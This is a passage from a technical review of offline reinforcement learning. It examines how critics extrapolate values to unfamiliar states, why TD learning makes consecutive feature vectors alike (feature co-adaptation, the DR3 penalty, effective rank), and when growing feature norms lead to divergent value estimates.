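In the three-room building, the two recorded doors have targets of 10 and 9, so the constant is 9.5. The side doors are worth 0 but would be rated 9.5. Despite this large error, the robot would still choose the front door, rated 10, and the door in A would keep its correct target of 9. The constant does more harm in a low-value state. If the best recorded action there is worth 2 and an unrecorded one is rated at the mean of 5, the robot chooses the unrecorded one. The drift toward the constant may be weaker for an unrecorded action in a familiar state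 than at an unvisited state, because the familiar state is still part of the input.

When a critic has a separate output for each action, each output has its own constant, the mean target for that action. Kang and colleagues tested a one-step version of this with a network that predicted the reward for naming each of ten image classes or for abstaining. A correct class earned 1, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining gave 0, so the constant was 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to the images, the agent abstained more often, because these rewards gave abstaining the highest constant. If a risky action had the highest mean target, the same drift towards the constants would make the agent favour that action in every unfamiliar state.

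Results with fixed labels do not fully establish what happens with TD targets. Once training with squared error has converged, the output bias equals the mean target minus the average of w · phi(s,a) over the data, so it equals the mean target only if that average is zero, as in the two-point example. A critic with no output bias would return 0 if its features vanished completely, although biases in earlier layers normally prevent that. Kang and colleagues found that the biases together came close to the optimal constant, but they measured this with fixed labels.

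Pretraining can also change which examples determine the constant. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned a language model to predict whether an answer was correct (1) or wrong (0). Half of the answers to familiar training questions were correct. Predictions on new unfamiliar questions approached 1 when all the answers to unfamiliar training questions were correct, and 0 when all were wrong. The model therefore fell back to the average for the unfamiliar examples rather than the whole dataset. By analogy, a critic built on a pretrained network might fall back to the mean target of the states that its pretraining covered poorly.

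### Evidence from trained critics

Several studies have looked at what critics predict in unfamiliar states, but none compared those predictions with the mean target. In the earliest, *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues trained a value network on the pixels of Amidar, a video game in which the player fills in line segments while avoiding enemies. They changed the game slightly, for example by moving the player's starting position or filling in a few segments in advance. The network overestimated the value of the changed states in every condition, whereas its errors in the ordinary game were small and roughly balanced around zero.

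A constant prediction would produce this pattern, because rewards in the game were never negative, making the mean target positive, while in the worst cases the agent mostly stood still and earned almost nothing. But a network whose estimates hardly responded to the changes would also have overrated these states. The last-layer features did respond somewhat, since the agent did worst in states whose features were farthest from those of the training data.

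More recent results partly support this. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) tested a driving agent on combinations of vehicles missing from its data. Its critic gave these combinations values similar to those of familiar states, whether the agent later succeeded or failed. The critic was trained with CQL, which lowers some estimates by design, so the constant it falls back to need not be the mean target.

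In *WCM* (2026), a robot's critic estimated the value of observations from 1,000 positions within the robot's reach. When the scene changed, the baseline critic distinguished less clearly between positions, as we would expect if its estimates drifted towards a constant. At a few positions, however, its estimates were far too high or too low.

Evidence from state vectors is harder to interpret. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) placed simulated walking robots in states taken from other agents' runs. The critics' value estimates were far lower for these states than for states from their own agents' runs, even when the robot then carried on successfully. A fallback to the mean target over the whole training run could produce such low estimates, because early attempts earn little. Linear extrapolation with a downward slope would also explain them.

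One method depends on how the feature norm behaves in unfamiliar states. *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-only Experience* (2022) sets the value of a state to 1 minus its feature norm, on the assumption that unfamiliar states have random features and so get low values. If the features of unfamiliar states shrank towards zero instead, those states would get values near 1, the highest possible. Agents trained with this formula consistently solved a simulated kitchen task, which suggests that the norms did not shrink towards zero in that task.

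### A policy that searches for the maximum

The adversarial exception is a concern for reinforcement learning because a policy also searches for inputs with extreme outputs. Kang and colleagues made their adversarial digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. These images produced longer feature vectors than ordinary digits at every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the search aligns the input with the weights, the opposite of what happens with most unfamiliar images.

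An actor that learns continuous actions follows the gradient of Q with respect to the action. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) uses almost the same procedure to find errors in a learned objective. It starts from recorded inputs, follows the learned objective's gradient uphill and treats the results as adversarial inputs whose predicted values may be far too high.

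The resemblance is weaker when the search can change only a few coordinates. Suppose the output changes by 0.05 per unit of each coordinate, and every coordinate moves by 0.1. With 784 pixels, moving each one in the best direction raises the output by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92, while random directions typically change it by 0.14. With six motor commands, the figures are 0.03 and about 0.012, so the search gains much less over random changes. However, an actor can move a command across its whole range. An agent that chooses among a few buttons doesn't follow a gradient, but it still picks the highest estimate.

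A policy can also search through states by choosing actions that lead to overrated ones. Suppose a critic rates 995 of 1,000 unfamiliar positions at 5 and the other five at 20. The average is 5.075, so a measure like the one Kang and colleagues used would show a critic close to its constant. A policy that can reach all 1,000 positions would choose actions that lead to one of the five rated 20.

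## Why does temporal-difference training make the features of consecutive states alike?

A TD update for a recorded pair (s,a) also changes the estimate for the next pair (s',a'), by an amount that depends on the tangent kernel between the two. Because Q = w · phi, the gradient of Q with respect to the output weights w is phi, so these weights contribute phi(s,a) · phi(s',a') to the kernel. Kumar and colleagues found that this dot product often keeps growing during training, although the TD loss has no explicit term for increasing it. They call this effect feature co-adaptation.

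### Two norms and a cosine

The dot product of two feature vectors is the product of their norms (lengths) and the cosine of the angle between them, so longer vectors or a smaller angle can raise it. Suppose both vectors have length 2 and their cosine is 0.25, which gives a dot product of 1. Turning them to point in the same direction raises it to 4, and so does doubling both lengths at the original angle. Turning can't raise it any further because a cosine can't exceed 1, but lengthening the vectors can raise it without limit.

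Kumar and colleagues also tracked the cosine in 2021, and on Atari games it was close to 1. This is not very surprising, because consecutive frames look almost the same and ReLU features are never negative. On two simulated walking robots, Ant and Walker2d, the cosine rose to nearly 1 and levelled off. On Hopper it fell while the dot product kept rising, which can only happen if the feature vectors get longer. The features of consecutive pairs became nearly parallel in most of these tasks, but once the cosine is close to 1, any further large growth in the dot product has to come from the norms.

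### Four kinds of target

To find out what causes the growth, Kumar and colleagues trained value networks on two Atari games, using 1% of the experience that DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent, had stored while learning to play. They compared four kinds of target.

| Method | What the target contains | Feature dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | The discounted reward that the recorded agent went on to collect | Low and flat |
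| Offline SARSA | The reward plus the estimate for the action that the agent took next | Low and flat |
| TD-learning | The reward plus the average estimate over actions drawn from the data-collecting policy | Keeps rising |
| Q-learning | The reward plus the highest estimate at the next state | Keeps rising |

The dot products kept rising while the average Q-value over the dataset stabilized, so the rise was not simply a side effect of exploding values. However, the TD-learning network did eventually become unstable and give wrong values. A stable average also doesn't prove that every estimate had stabilized, because increases at some state-action pairs can offset decreases at others.

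The most informative comparison is between offline SARSA and TD-learning. Both bootstrap, and both estimate the value of the policy that collected the data, so their targets should agree on average, but TD-learning also uses the estimates for out-of-sample actions. The dot products grew under TD-learning but not under offline SARSA, so bootstrapping made them grow only when it used out-of-sample actions.

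The same difference appeared in a maze of 16 by 16 cells, with only 256 recorded steps from a policy that chose the best action 70% of the time. The dot products of the two methods rose together at first. Then TD-learning's grew larger than offline SARSA's, which levelled off or fell. On five more Atari games, the dot products rose for both DQN and CQL, which deliberately lowers some estimates. Average values stayed level except on Seaquest, where DQN's values diverged some time after its dot products began rising.

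### How noise chooses among perfect fits

Kumar and colleagues attribute the growth to noise in training. They start with ordinary regression, where a network with more parameters than data points can usually fit every target in many different ways.

Consider a network so small that its value is the product of one output weight p and one feature f, and suppose that training can set both directly. If the only target is 4, then (p, f) = (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) all fit perfectly. Without noise, gradient descent stops at whichever solution it reaches first. Now let the target jitter around 4. If e is the current estimate minus the noisy target and η is the learning rate, one step changes p by −ηef and f by −ηep. Multiplying this out gives

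new (p² − f²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (p² − f²).

The gap between the two squares shrinks in proportion to the squared error, so the effects of positive and negative errors don't cancel. Starting from (1, 4), a step with a learning rate of 0.1 and a noisy target of 5 leads to (1.4, 4.1), and the gap shrinks from 15 to 14.85. Later steps pull the product back towards 4 and shrink the gap further. Over many steps, the network drifts along the curve of perfect fits to (2, 2).

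That solution also has the shortest gradient. The gradient of the value pf with respect to (p, f) is (f, p), and its squared length is p² + f², which is 17 at (1, 4) and 8 at (2, 2). Earlier work on supervised learning, on which Kumar and colleagues build, found the same tendency in large networks, where noise in the targets favours solutions with a small sum of squared gradient norms over the training data. This sum is an implicit regularizer, meaning that training tends to reduce it even though the loss doesn't contain it.

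### The term that bootstrapping adds

For TD learning, Kumar and colleagues start the network at a solution where every recorded step has zero TD error, add random noise to each update, and examine whether the parameters stay nearby. This depends on a matrix G, which describes how the average update changes when the parameters move slightly. In some directions, the average update pulls the parameters back. But G's rank is at most the number of recorded steps, and a large network has far more parameters than that, so most directions are flat, meaning that nothing pulls the parameters back along them. The small second-order effects of the noise accumulate in these directions, and the parameters drift.

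Their Theorem 3.1 gives two conditions under which such a solution attracts training. No eigenvalue of G may have a negative real part, and any complex eigenvalue must have a positive one. Otherwise small deviations would grow or keep circling. Along the flat directions, the solution must also be a stationary point of an implicit regularizer, so that the drift vanishes. The general formula contains a matrix that describes how noise accumulates in each direction. If it accumulates equally in all of them, the regularizer simplifies to

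R = sum over recorded steps of ( |g|² − gamma × g · g' ),

where g is the gradient of Q at the recorded pair and g' is the gradient at the next pair. The squared norm is the quantity already familiar from regression. The product g · g' is there because of bootstrapping, and its minus sign means that a larger dot product lowers R. If only the output weights count, the gradients are the features themselves:

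R = sum of ( |phi(s,a)|² − gamma × phi(s,a) · phi(s',a') ).

The derivation treats g' as a constant, just as TD learning treats the target as a constant. In the proof, the drift draws g towards gamma times g'. For parallel gradients of length 10 and 20 and a discount factor of 0.9, it draws the shorter one towards a length of 18. (Differentiating the printed formula for R gives the squared norm twice the relative weight that it has in the proof. The signs of the two terms are the same either way.)

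This mechanism requires features that can change. In a linear model with fixed features, the gradient at each pair does not depend on the weights, so R is constant and the drift cannot reduce it.

### Why recorded next actions are harmless

For any two vectors, twice their dot product is at most the sum of their squared lengths. Suppose that every next pair is itself the starting pair of a recorded step, and that no pair follows two different steps. The gradients g' are then the same vectors as the gradients g, in a different order. Adding up the inequality over all steps shows that the sum of g · g' is at most the sum of |g|², and therefore

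R ≥ (1 − gamma) × sum of |g|².

With a discount factor of 0.9, R is always at least a tenth of the summed squared gradient norm. Suppose two recorded pairs lead to each other and have parallel gradients of length 10. Then R = 2 × (100 − 90) = 20. Doubling both lengths quadruples the dot product, but it also raises R to 80. The way to lower R is to shorten the gradients, as in regression. The drift also shortens them, because it moves each gradient towards 0.9 times the next one around the loop. This agrees with the flat curves of offline SARSA.

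R loses this lower bound when the next state-action pair is not in the data. That pair's gradient, g', then appears only in the dot product, so R has no squared norm to penalize its length. For example, if g has length 10 and g' is parallel to it, R is 100 − 90 = 10 when g' has length 10, 1 when g' has length 11, and −80 when g' has length 20. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect large dot products at any solution that training converges to when the targets use out-of-sample actions.

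The stability condition still limits how low R can go. At zero TD error, the simplified R equals the trace of G, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, so R cannot be negative if none of them has a negative real part. For a solution that attracts training, the lowest possible R therefore falls from (1 − gamma) times the summed squared norms to 0. As R approaches 0, the drift brings the network closer to the point where its solution stops being stable. This follows from the formulas, but no experiment here measured R during training.

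The floor requires the next pair to also be the start of an update, so recording the next action does not guarantee it. If a recording shows the robot entering room C and leaving by its exit, but the dataset keeps only the step into C, R contains no squared norm for the exit's gradient. This may matter for the Atari experiment, because Kumar and colleagues describe the next pairs in offline SARSA as part of the dataset but also describe the data as a uniform 1% sample. If they sampled individual steps, most next pairs would never start an update, and the low dot products would need another explanation.

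### How much the theorem assumes

Besides zero TD error and a small learning rate, the proof requires G to have the highest rank that the data allow. The noise, G and the gradients on the dataset must span the same set of directions, and the main directions of G must roughly line up with those of the noise and of the gradients. Without this alignment, noisy TD learning may not stay near the solution. The proof also requires the second and third derivatives of Q to change smoothly, which they do not at the bends of a ReLU network.

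The form of the noise is a modelling choice, because nobody knows what noise a real training run produces, and the result in the small network depends heavily on that choice. Suppose the target is a reward plus gamma times the value of an unrecorded action, and that value is p × f', with the same output weight p and a separate feature f'. The simplified R is then p² + f² − gamma × f × f', so minimizing R would favour a larger product of the two features. But a training step still changes only p and f, and the gap between p² and f² still shrinks by the factor 1 − η²e², whatever the value of f'. Target noise therefore leads to weights of equal size, but doesn't also push the features to become more similar or longer. In a real network f and f' depend on shared weights, and many recorded steps interact, so this example doesn't refute the explanation, but it does show that bootstrapping and target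 noise don't produce co-adaptation in every network.

The analysis also leaves out target networks, the slowly refreshed copies that might weaken the coupling between estimate and target. In the maze, Kumar and colleagues refreshed the copy every 5 to 500 training steps. Lengthening the interval from 5 to 10 steps lowered the dot products, but they rose rapidly at much longer intervals. With CQL, too, the slowest refresh ended with the highest dot products. Kumar and colleagues leave open why this happens.

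Yue and colleagues argue that the near-zero loss the theorem requires is mostly absent in practice. Kumar and colleagues have some evidence to the contrary. When they continued training DQN and CQL from well-performing networks, the losses were generally small while the dot products increased. But any remaining TD error moves the parameters in proportion to the learning rate, whereas the drift is proportional to the square of the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0001, even a modest persistent error could outweigh the drift.

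Yue and colleagues' own explanation, self-excitation, requires neither zero error nor noise. The values and the weights grow together, so dot products would rise because the feature vectors get longer. That fits a run like Seaquest, where the values diverged. It fits less well with the other Atari games, where dot products rose for a long time while the average value stayed level.

### Alike without noise

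Some resemblance between features arises even in the simplest model of joint training. Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, give every state its own freely adjustable feature vector and let all states share the output weights w. TD learning then changes the features of state s by

learning rate × how often s occurs × TD error at s × w.

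All feature vectors move along the same vector w. Suppose two consecutive states start with the perpendicular features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and w = (1, 1). If both values are too low and training adds 3w to each while w stays fixed, the features become (4, 3) and (3, 4), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.96. Consecutive states often need similar corrections because their true values are similar. But regression on returns also moves features along w, so this shared direction can explain why features become parallel but not why their dot products keep growing only when the targets use out-of-sample actions.

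The growth even disappears in one version of the model, in which the output weights learn so fast that they are always at their best TD solution for the current features. Tang and Munos prove that the matrix of dot products between the feature coordinates, taken over all states, then stays constant, so the sum of the squared feature norms over all states does too. Individual vectors can still turn, but one can grow only if others shrink. In ordinary training, both sets of weights usually learn at the same rate, so this guarantee does not apply.

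In *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) ask which features TD learning converges to. Under a fixed policy, a transition matrix lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state. An eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every state. If its eigenvalue is 0.9, the average number at the next state is 0.9 times the current one. If its eigenvalue is close to 1, the numbers change slowly, on average, from step to step. Le Lan and colleagues prove that a set of d features built from eigenvectors is unstable unless it uses those with the d largest eigenvalues. TD learning should therefore either reach the slowly changing features, which are similar at consecutive states, or fail to converge.

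The theorem requires real eigenvectors, equally frequent states, output weights that are always optimal, and a network that predicts future visits to every state instead of a single reward. When three states follow one another in a circle, the eigenvectors are not all real, and two features keep rotating without settling. When moves between any two states are equally likely in both directions, regression on returns learns the same features as TD learning, so slowly changing features can arise without bootstrapping.

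TD updates also have an effect that works against large dot products. They are *semi-gradient* updates, meaning that they treat their target as fixed. In *Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-Gradient Q-Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) constructed a small problem in which every reward is −0.1 and the first state has two actions. Each state has a single feature, and Q is that feature times a weight for the action. The feature is 0.1 in the first state and about 0.161 in the state that follows the second action. Two settings of the weights give zero TD error on the recorded steps. One gives the second action a value of +0.22, which must be wrong because all rewards are negative.

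At this false solution, raising the second action's weight by 1 raises its estimate by 0.1 but its target by 0.9 × 0.161 = 0.145, so any small error grows. The solution fails the stability condition of Theorem 3.1 because the discounted dot product, 0.0145, exceeds the squared feature norm, 0.01. Gradient descent that also differentiates the target can settle there, but when Yin and colleagues switched to the semi-gradient, training moved from the false solution to the other one. The same happened in a two-layer network with 100 neurons. If the drift that Kumar and colleagues describe is real, it increases dot products only up to the point where this instability begins.

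Recent theory suggests that more noise need not lead to co-adaptation. In *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) study infinitely wide two-layer networks with random noise on every parameter and a penalty on large weights. Training converges exponentially to a single solution, with no flat directions left to drift along, if the noise and penalty pull the network towards the best fit for the current targets strongly enough compared with how much the targets move. This convergence comes with a bias in the learned values, for which they prove an upper limit. The result doesn't contradict Theorem 3.1 because it assumes activation functions with bounded outputs, which excludes ReLU.

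In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze ReLU networks without the zero-error assumption. They study a two-layer network that takes one training step between updates of its target network. In their constructed environments, the average TD target is a quadratic function of the state. The first informative update aligns the hidden features with that function, and an imperfect estimate for a later time step can produce useful features at an earlier one that earns no reward. Bootstrapping therefore produces useful features here long before the errors are small. But each time step has its own network, so consecutive states share no parameters and the coupling that causes co-adaptation is absent.

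### Evidence that TD learning separates states

Two older studies seem to contradict Kumar and colleagues. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) measured how a training step at one moment of an Atari game changes the TD loss at moments shortly before and after. With Q-learning, the improvement at neighbouring moments was less than a tenth of that with regression on fixed targets. They also found that, on MsPacman, the gradients at neighbouring states pointed in more similar directions when the targets relied less on bootstrapping.

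Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a network trained by TD learns to treat neighbouring states separately because it fits the jagged parts of the value function first. When values are stored in a table, TD learning reduces the error along each eigenvector of the transition matrix at the rate 1 − gamma × λ, where λ is the eigenvalue. With a discount factor gamma of 0.9, the rate is 0.1 for a pattern that is constant across states and 1.9, or 19 times higher, for one that flips its sign at every step. On tasks with frequent rewards, they found that TD-trained networks generalized less between states than untrained networks did.

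The results conflict partly because the two groups measured different things. Suppose one training step raises the values of all states by 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, every target rises by 0.99, so the TD error at a neighbouring state changes by only 0.01. The step can therefore leave the neighbour's TD loss almost unchanged even when the features are strongly coupled, which would look like weak generalization in the Q-learning test of Bengio and colleagues. Their comparison of gradients on MsPacman is harder to explain this way. But it used recorded trajectories, where Theorem 3.1 predicts no growth in dot products. Gradients of the whole network can also differ between two states whose last-layer features are nearly parallel.

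## Does feature co-adaptation harm the learned policy?

Large dot products between consecutive feature vectors could harm a policy through poor discrimination, instability or false value at unvisited states. Discrimination is poor when a good action and a bad one have nearly the same features, because the output weights then give them nearly the same value. Instability means that further training makes a good network worse. False value arises when an unvisited state has features like those of a valuable recorded state and gets an estimate that is too high. All three can lower the agent's score, which is what most experiments measure.

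### When similar features are correct

When rewards are rare and the discount factor is close to 1, consecutive states usually have similar values, so similar features often reflect the task correctly. Suppose a corridor of rooms ends at an exit that gives a reward of 10, with no other rewards and a discount factor of 0.9. Counting back from the exit, the true values are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on. A critic can represent them exactly with a single feature that equals 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, multiplied by an output weight of 10. The values are exact even though the features for all the rooms point in the same direction.

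The same features become risky when data are missing. At every step inside the corridor, the estimate matches its target for any output weight w; for example, 0.81w = 0.9 × 0.9w. Only the rewarded last step fixes the weight at 10. If the dataset lacks that step, a weight of 20 fits just as well and doubles every value. If the last room's feature were also 1.2 instead of 1, self-excitation would occur, because raising the weight by 1 would raise the estimate in the room before it by 0.9 but the target by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

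Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for fixed features. Linear TD learning does not converge if

sum of phi(s,a) · phi(s',a') ≥ (1/gamma) × sum of |phi(s,a)|²,

where both sums run over the recorded steps. Parallel vectors of equal length don't meet this condition, since 1/gamma is greater than 1. The feature vectors of the next pairs must be longer overall, by at least about 1% when gamma is 0.99. Similar direction alone is therefore not enough to trigger this kind of instability.

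Li and colleagues prove that TD learning can also produce features that improve a two-layer critic's predictions. They compare an ordinary TD update with one that uses the same data and targets but changes only the output weights and biases. The ordinary update responds 2(d + 1) times as strongly to the informative part of the target, where d is the number of observation coordinates. With enough data and a wide enough network, it also gives a smaller prediction error, and this gain must come from the change in the hidden features. Over many updates, the error shrinks exponentially towards a floor that depends on the sample size and the width. The theorem allows an additional offset, but it is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the policy.

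This setting is very different from offline reinforcement learning. The observations cover a sphere evenly, so no region stays unvisited as data accumulate. The agent picks actions at random while it collects data, and every update uses fresh episodes. The result for many updates also requires two actions, a reward only at the last step and transition probabilities of a special quadratic form. The theorems don't cover a single network that serves all time steps and trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset.

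### Training on from a good network

In 2021 Kumar and colleagues took networks that already played Atari games well and had fairly small dot products, and continued training them with DQN and CQL. The policies began to deteriorate immediately, and the dot products rose. On Asterix, CQL's score fell from 5,000 to about 2,000 over 100 rounds of training, and the trend on Breakout was similar.

The losses generally stayed small, so a failure to fit the targets doesn't explain the decline. Out-of-distribution actions, the usual explanation, don't directly explain it either, because CQL is designed to correct for them, though its targets can still use out-of-sample actions.

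If the network overrates an unrecorded action, like taking the side door in the three-room building, the policy can wrongly choose it while the loss stays low. The Atari runs may have failed this way, but the scores and losses alone aren't enough to confirm it.

The rise in dot products could also be a by-product of whatever was damaging the policy, and a related experiment gives some reason to suspect another cause. In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) trained an agent online and then split it into two copies. One copy was frozen and kept playing to supply data, while the other continued to learn from those data. The learner's score collapsed with Q-learning. It also fell with regression on the returns that the frozen copy went on to collect, though less on most games. This kind of regression uses no bootstrapping,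 and it kept dot products low in Kumar and colleagues' tests. Part of the decline after a restart therefore probably has a cause other than co-adaptation, although Gulcehre and colleagues tracked rank in this experiment, not dot products.

### The DR3 penalty

A stronger test is to hold the dot products down and see whether the policy improves. Kumar and colleagues did this by adding a penalty, DR3, to the loss of an existing method:

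new loss = old loss + c0 × sum of phi(s,a) · phi(s',a').

The coefficient c0 sets the strength of the penalty, which counteracts the part of the implicit regularizer that favours large dot products. Gradients flow through both feature vectors. Blocking the gradient through the next pair's features worked slightly less well but still gave most of the gain.

With DR3, the CQL agent that started at 5,000 on Asterix ended at about 4,300 instead of 2,000. This comparison also controls for a possible selection effect, since a network chosen for its high score may have been lucky and would then tend to do worse later. Both runs started from a good network, and only the one without DR3 collapsed.

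The larger test covered 17 Atari games and two base methods, CQL and REM. REM trains an ensemble of Q-estimates on shared features. The scores below are averaged over all of training, so a method that peaks early and then declines scores poorly. They are interquartile means, which leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
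| Random 1% of DQN's experience | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% of DQN's experience | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% of DQN's experience | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in any of the six comparisons. DR3 did not entirely stop scores from falling below their peaks late in training.

Kumar and colleagues trained CQL on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze. They trained for 2 and 3 million steps instead of the usual 1 million, and at three times the usual learning rate.

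| Maze and dataset | CQL, 2 million | With DR3, 2 million | CQL, 3 million | With DR3, 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 84.0 | 85.3 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Small, diverse | 45.7 | 40.7 | 36.3 | 52.0 |
| Medium, play | 24.0 | 73.0 | 16.0 | 71.3 |
| Medium, diverse | 32.7 | 67.0 | 48.3 | 61.7 |
| Large, play | 3.3 | 28.0 | 0.3 | 26.3 |
| Large, diverse | 1.3 | 25.7 | 0.0 | 28.3 |

These conditions test stability, so the table shows how well each method withstands long training, not its best possible performance. There were only three runs per task. On the medium "play" task at 2 million steps, CQL's scores had a standard deviation of 28, compared with 4 for DR3, so the penalty made the results more consistent as well as better.

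The gains are good evidence that the penalty reduces instability, but weaker evidence that feature similarity caused the instability, because the penalty also falls when the feature vectors get shorter. Halving every feature vector cuts the penalty to a quarter, even if larger output weights keep the values the same. On Atari, the cosines were high but did not indicate when performance would degrade. On Hopper, the cosine fell even without the penalty, yet DR3 still lowered the dot products and steadied the scores. Feature length therefore matters in at least some tasks. Testing a penalty on length alone would help separate the effects of length and similarity.

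### A method that the penalty did not help

In 2023 Yue and colleagues tried DR3 on Diff-QL, whose policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action in several small steps. They searched thoroughly for a good DR3 coefficient but found no substantive improvement in stability or performance. They report this in one sentence, without scores, so it is weaker evidence than a full comparison would be.

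Diff-QL had plenty of room to improve on the two large AntMaze tasks, where its best scores during training were 49.0 and 61.7 but its averages near the end were 1.6 and 4.4. DR3 is meant to prevent this kind of decline, and layer normalization did stabilize Diff-QL.

One possible explanation is that DR3 acts only on the last layer's features, whereas the tangent kernel sums contributions from all layers, so the penalty could leave much of the coupling between an estimate and its target intact. Another is that CQL also restrains its values by other means, which may leave less coupling for the penalty to reduce. Neither explanation has direct experimental support. The type of method doesn't explain the result either, because BRAC, like Diff-QL, keeps its policy close to the data, and DR3 raised BRAC's median normalized score by 13.8 points.

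### Effective rank

Dot products compare two pairs at a time, while a related measure, the effective rank, describes how many directions the features use across a whole batch. It uses the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors. These values measure how strongly the features extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values, taken from the largest down, that make up at least 99% of their total. If they are 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5, the top two make up 90% and the top three 99.5%, so the effective rank is 3. Unlike the dot products, the effective rank stays the same when every feature vector doubles in length.

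A year before DR3, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) reported in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this rank collapses during offline training. On Atari, only 20 to 100 of 512 directions remained in use, and performance generally fell as the rank did. Neither using four times as much data nor starting each round of fitting with a fresh network prevented the collapse, but regression on observed returns avoided it.

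Their grid-world test bears directly on discrimination. The optimal values there are known, so they could measure how closely the best output weights could reproduce them from the learned features. The error rose steadily as the rank collapsed, and by the end of training the features could no longer represent the optimal values. On the Atari game Seaquest, the TD error also rose as the rank fell. Losses stayed low in the continued training in 2021, so the two experiments may have captured different failures.

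The 2020 paper also contains a proof, for a kernel model of Q-learning, that repeated bootstrapping tends to make strong patterns in the values dominate weak ones. But some of this dominance is present in the correct values too. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward pattern that persists from step to step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times its size, whereas one that shrinks to a tenth at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.1 times. The persistent pattern would come to dominate even if every fit were perfect, so a falling rank in this model is not by itself a sign of error.

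Kumar and colleagues also tried to keep the rank up with a penalty equal to the square of the largest singular value minus the square of the smallest. With it, DQN improved on all 16 offline Atari games, by a median of 74.5%, and CQL improved on 11 of 16, by a median of 14.1%. For agents that could still collect data, the penalty helped Rainbow, a DQN variant, but lowered DQN's median performance by 11.5%. They concluded that the penalty addresses a symptom, not the root cause.

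### Narrow and broad sweeps

Gulcehre and colleagues tested the link between rank and performance on a much larger scale in 2022. In a narrow sweep of Atari runs, with one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, higher rank correlated with higher scores. When they included more models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with a collapsed rank matched the best scores in the narrow sweep, and some with a high rank scored poorly.

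The relationship between feature rank and score depends partly on the activation function. Across 256 configurations on two games, rank and score were strongly correlated for ReLU networks but not for tanh networks. On Gravitar, ReLU networks with above-median rank had a normalized score 1.15 higher than the rest, while the gap for tanh networks was 0.19. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67 directions on average, without a matching improvement in performance.

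ReLU networks can lose rank through dead units, which output zero for every input. If 480 of 512 units are dead, the rank can't exceed 32. High learning rates killed many units, and the rank collapsed with them. This happened even in behaviour cloning, where a network learns to copy the recorded actions without bootstrapping. TD learning produced the collapse at lower learning rates. Dead units can lower both the rank and the score, which would make the two correlate in ReLU networks. Dead units add nothing to any dot product between features, so this way of losing rank is different from co-adaptation.

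Rank also failed to track performance in other comparisons. A strong auxiliary loss that trained the network to recognize altered versions of the same image prevented rank collapse but made the agent worse. In the experiment with the frozen copy, the learner's rank levelled off under Q-learning while its score collapsed, and its rank rose under regression on returns while its score fell. Kumar and colleagues found that REM had high-rank features and large dot products, and that adding DR3 lowered its rank but raised its scores. Effective rank is therefore a poor general measure of harm from co-adaptation, although an extreme collapse can leave the network unable to represent the right values.

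### Estimates beyond the data

The results for DR3 don't show whether the penalty makes values at unvisited states more accurate, because the scores could improve even if false value remained. A score depends on which action has the highest estimate. If a critic's estimates for every action in an unfamiliar state are 5 too high, the policy there is unaffected, but the error still enters any TD target that uses the state.

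Gulcehre and colleagues shifted or rescaled the screen during play to test agents on images unlike those in training. Over six games, DQN kept a larger share of its score than behaviour cloning did, although DQN's features had a much lower rank. Low-rank features are therefore compatible with good behaviour on altered inputs. But the two agents also had different training objectives, and the test did not measure the accuracy of DQN's values.

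Gulcehre and colleagues' closest evidence on false value comes from offline DQN agents trained for 20 million steps. On most of the Atari games, agents with a lower effective rank had larger value errors during play. Play can reach states missing from the dataset, but the comparison doesn't separate those states from familiar ones, or overestimates from underestimates. They suggest that extrapolation errors, passed on through the bootstrapped targets, may cause the rank to collapse. If so, the damaged features would result from false values at unseen actions rather than cause them.

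## When do growing norms turn into runaway values?

Take a single recorded transition, from a visited state to a next state with no data of its own. Every step pays a reward r and gamma is 0.9, so both states have a true value of r / (1 − 0.9) = 10r. Each state has one feature, which is 1 at the visited state and f' at the next one, and a single output weight w turns features into values. The estimate at the visited state is then w, and its target is r + 0.9 f'w. The two agree when

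w = r / (1 − 0.9 f').

When the next-state feature f' is 1, the estimate is 10r, which is correct. At f' = 1.05, a feature that is 5% too large, the estimate is about 18.2r, or 82% too high. At f' = 1.1, training still converges, but to 100r, ten times the correct value. Once f' passes 1/0.9, or about 1.11, training no longer converges. At f' = 1.2, for example, raising w by 1 raises the estimate by 1 but the target by 1.08, so with positive rewards the estimate grows without bound.

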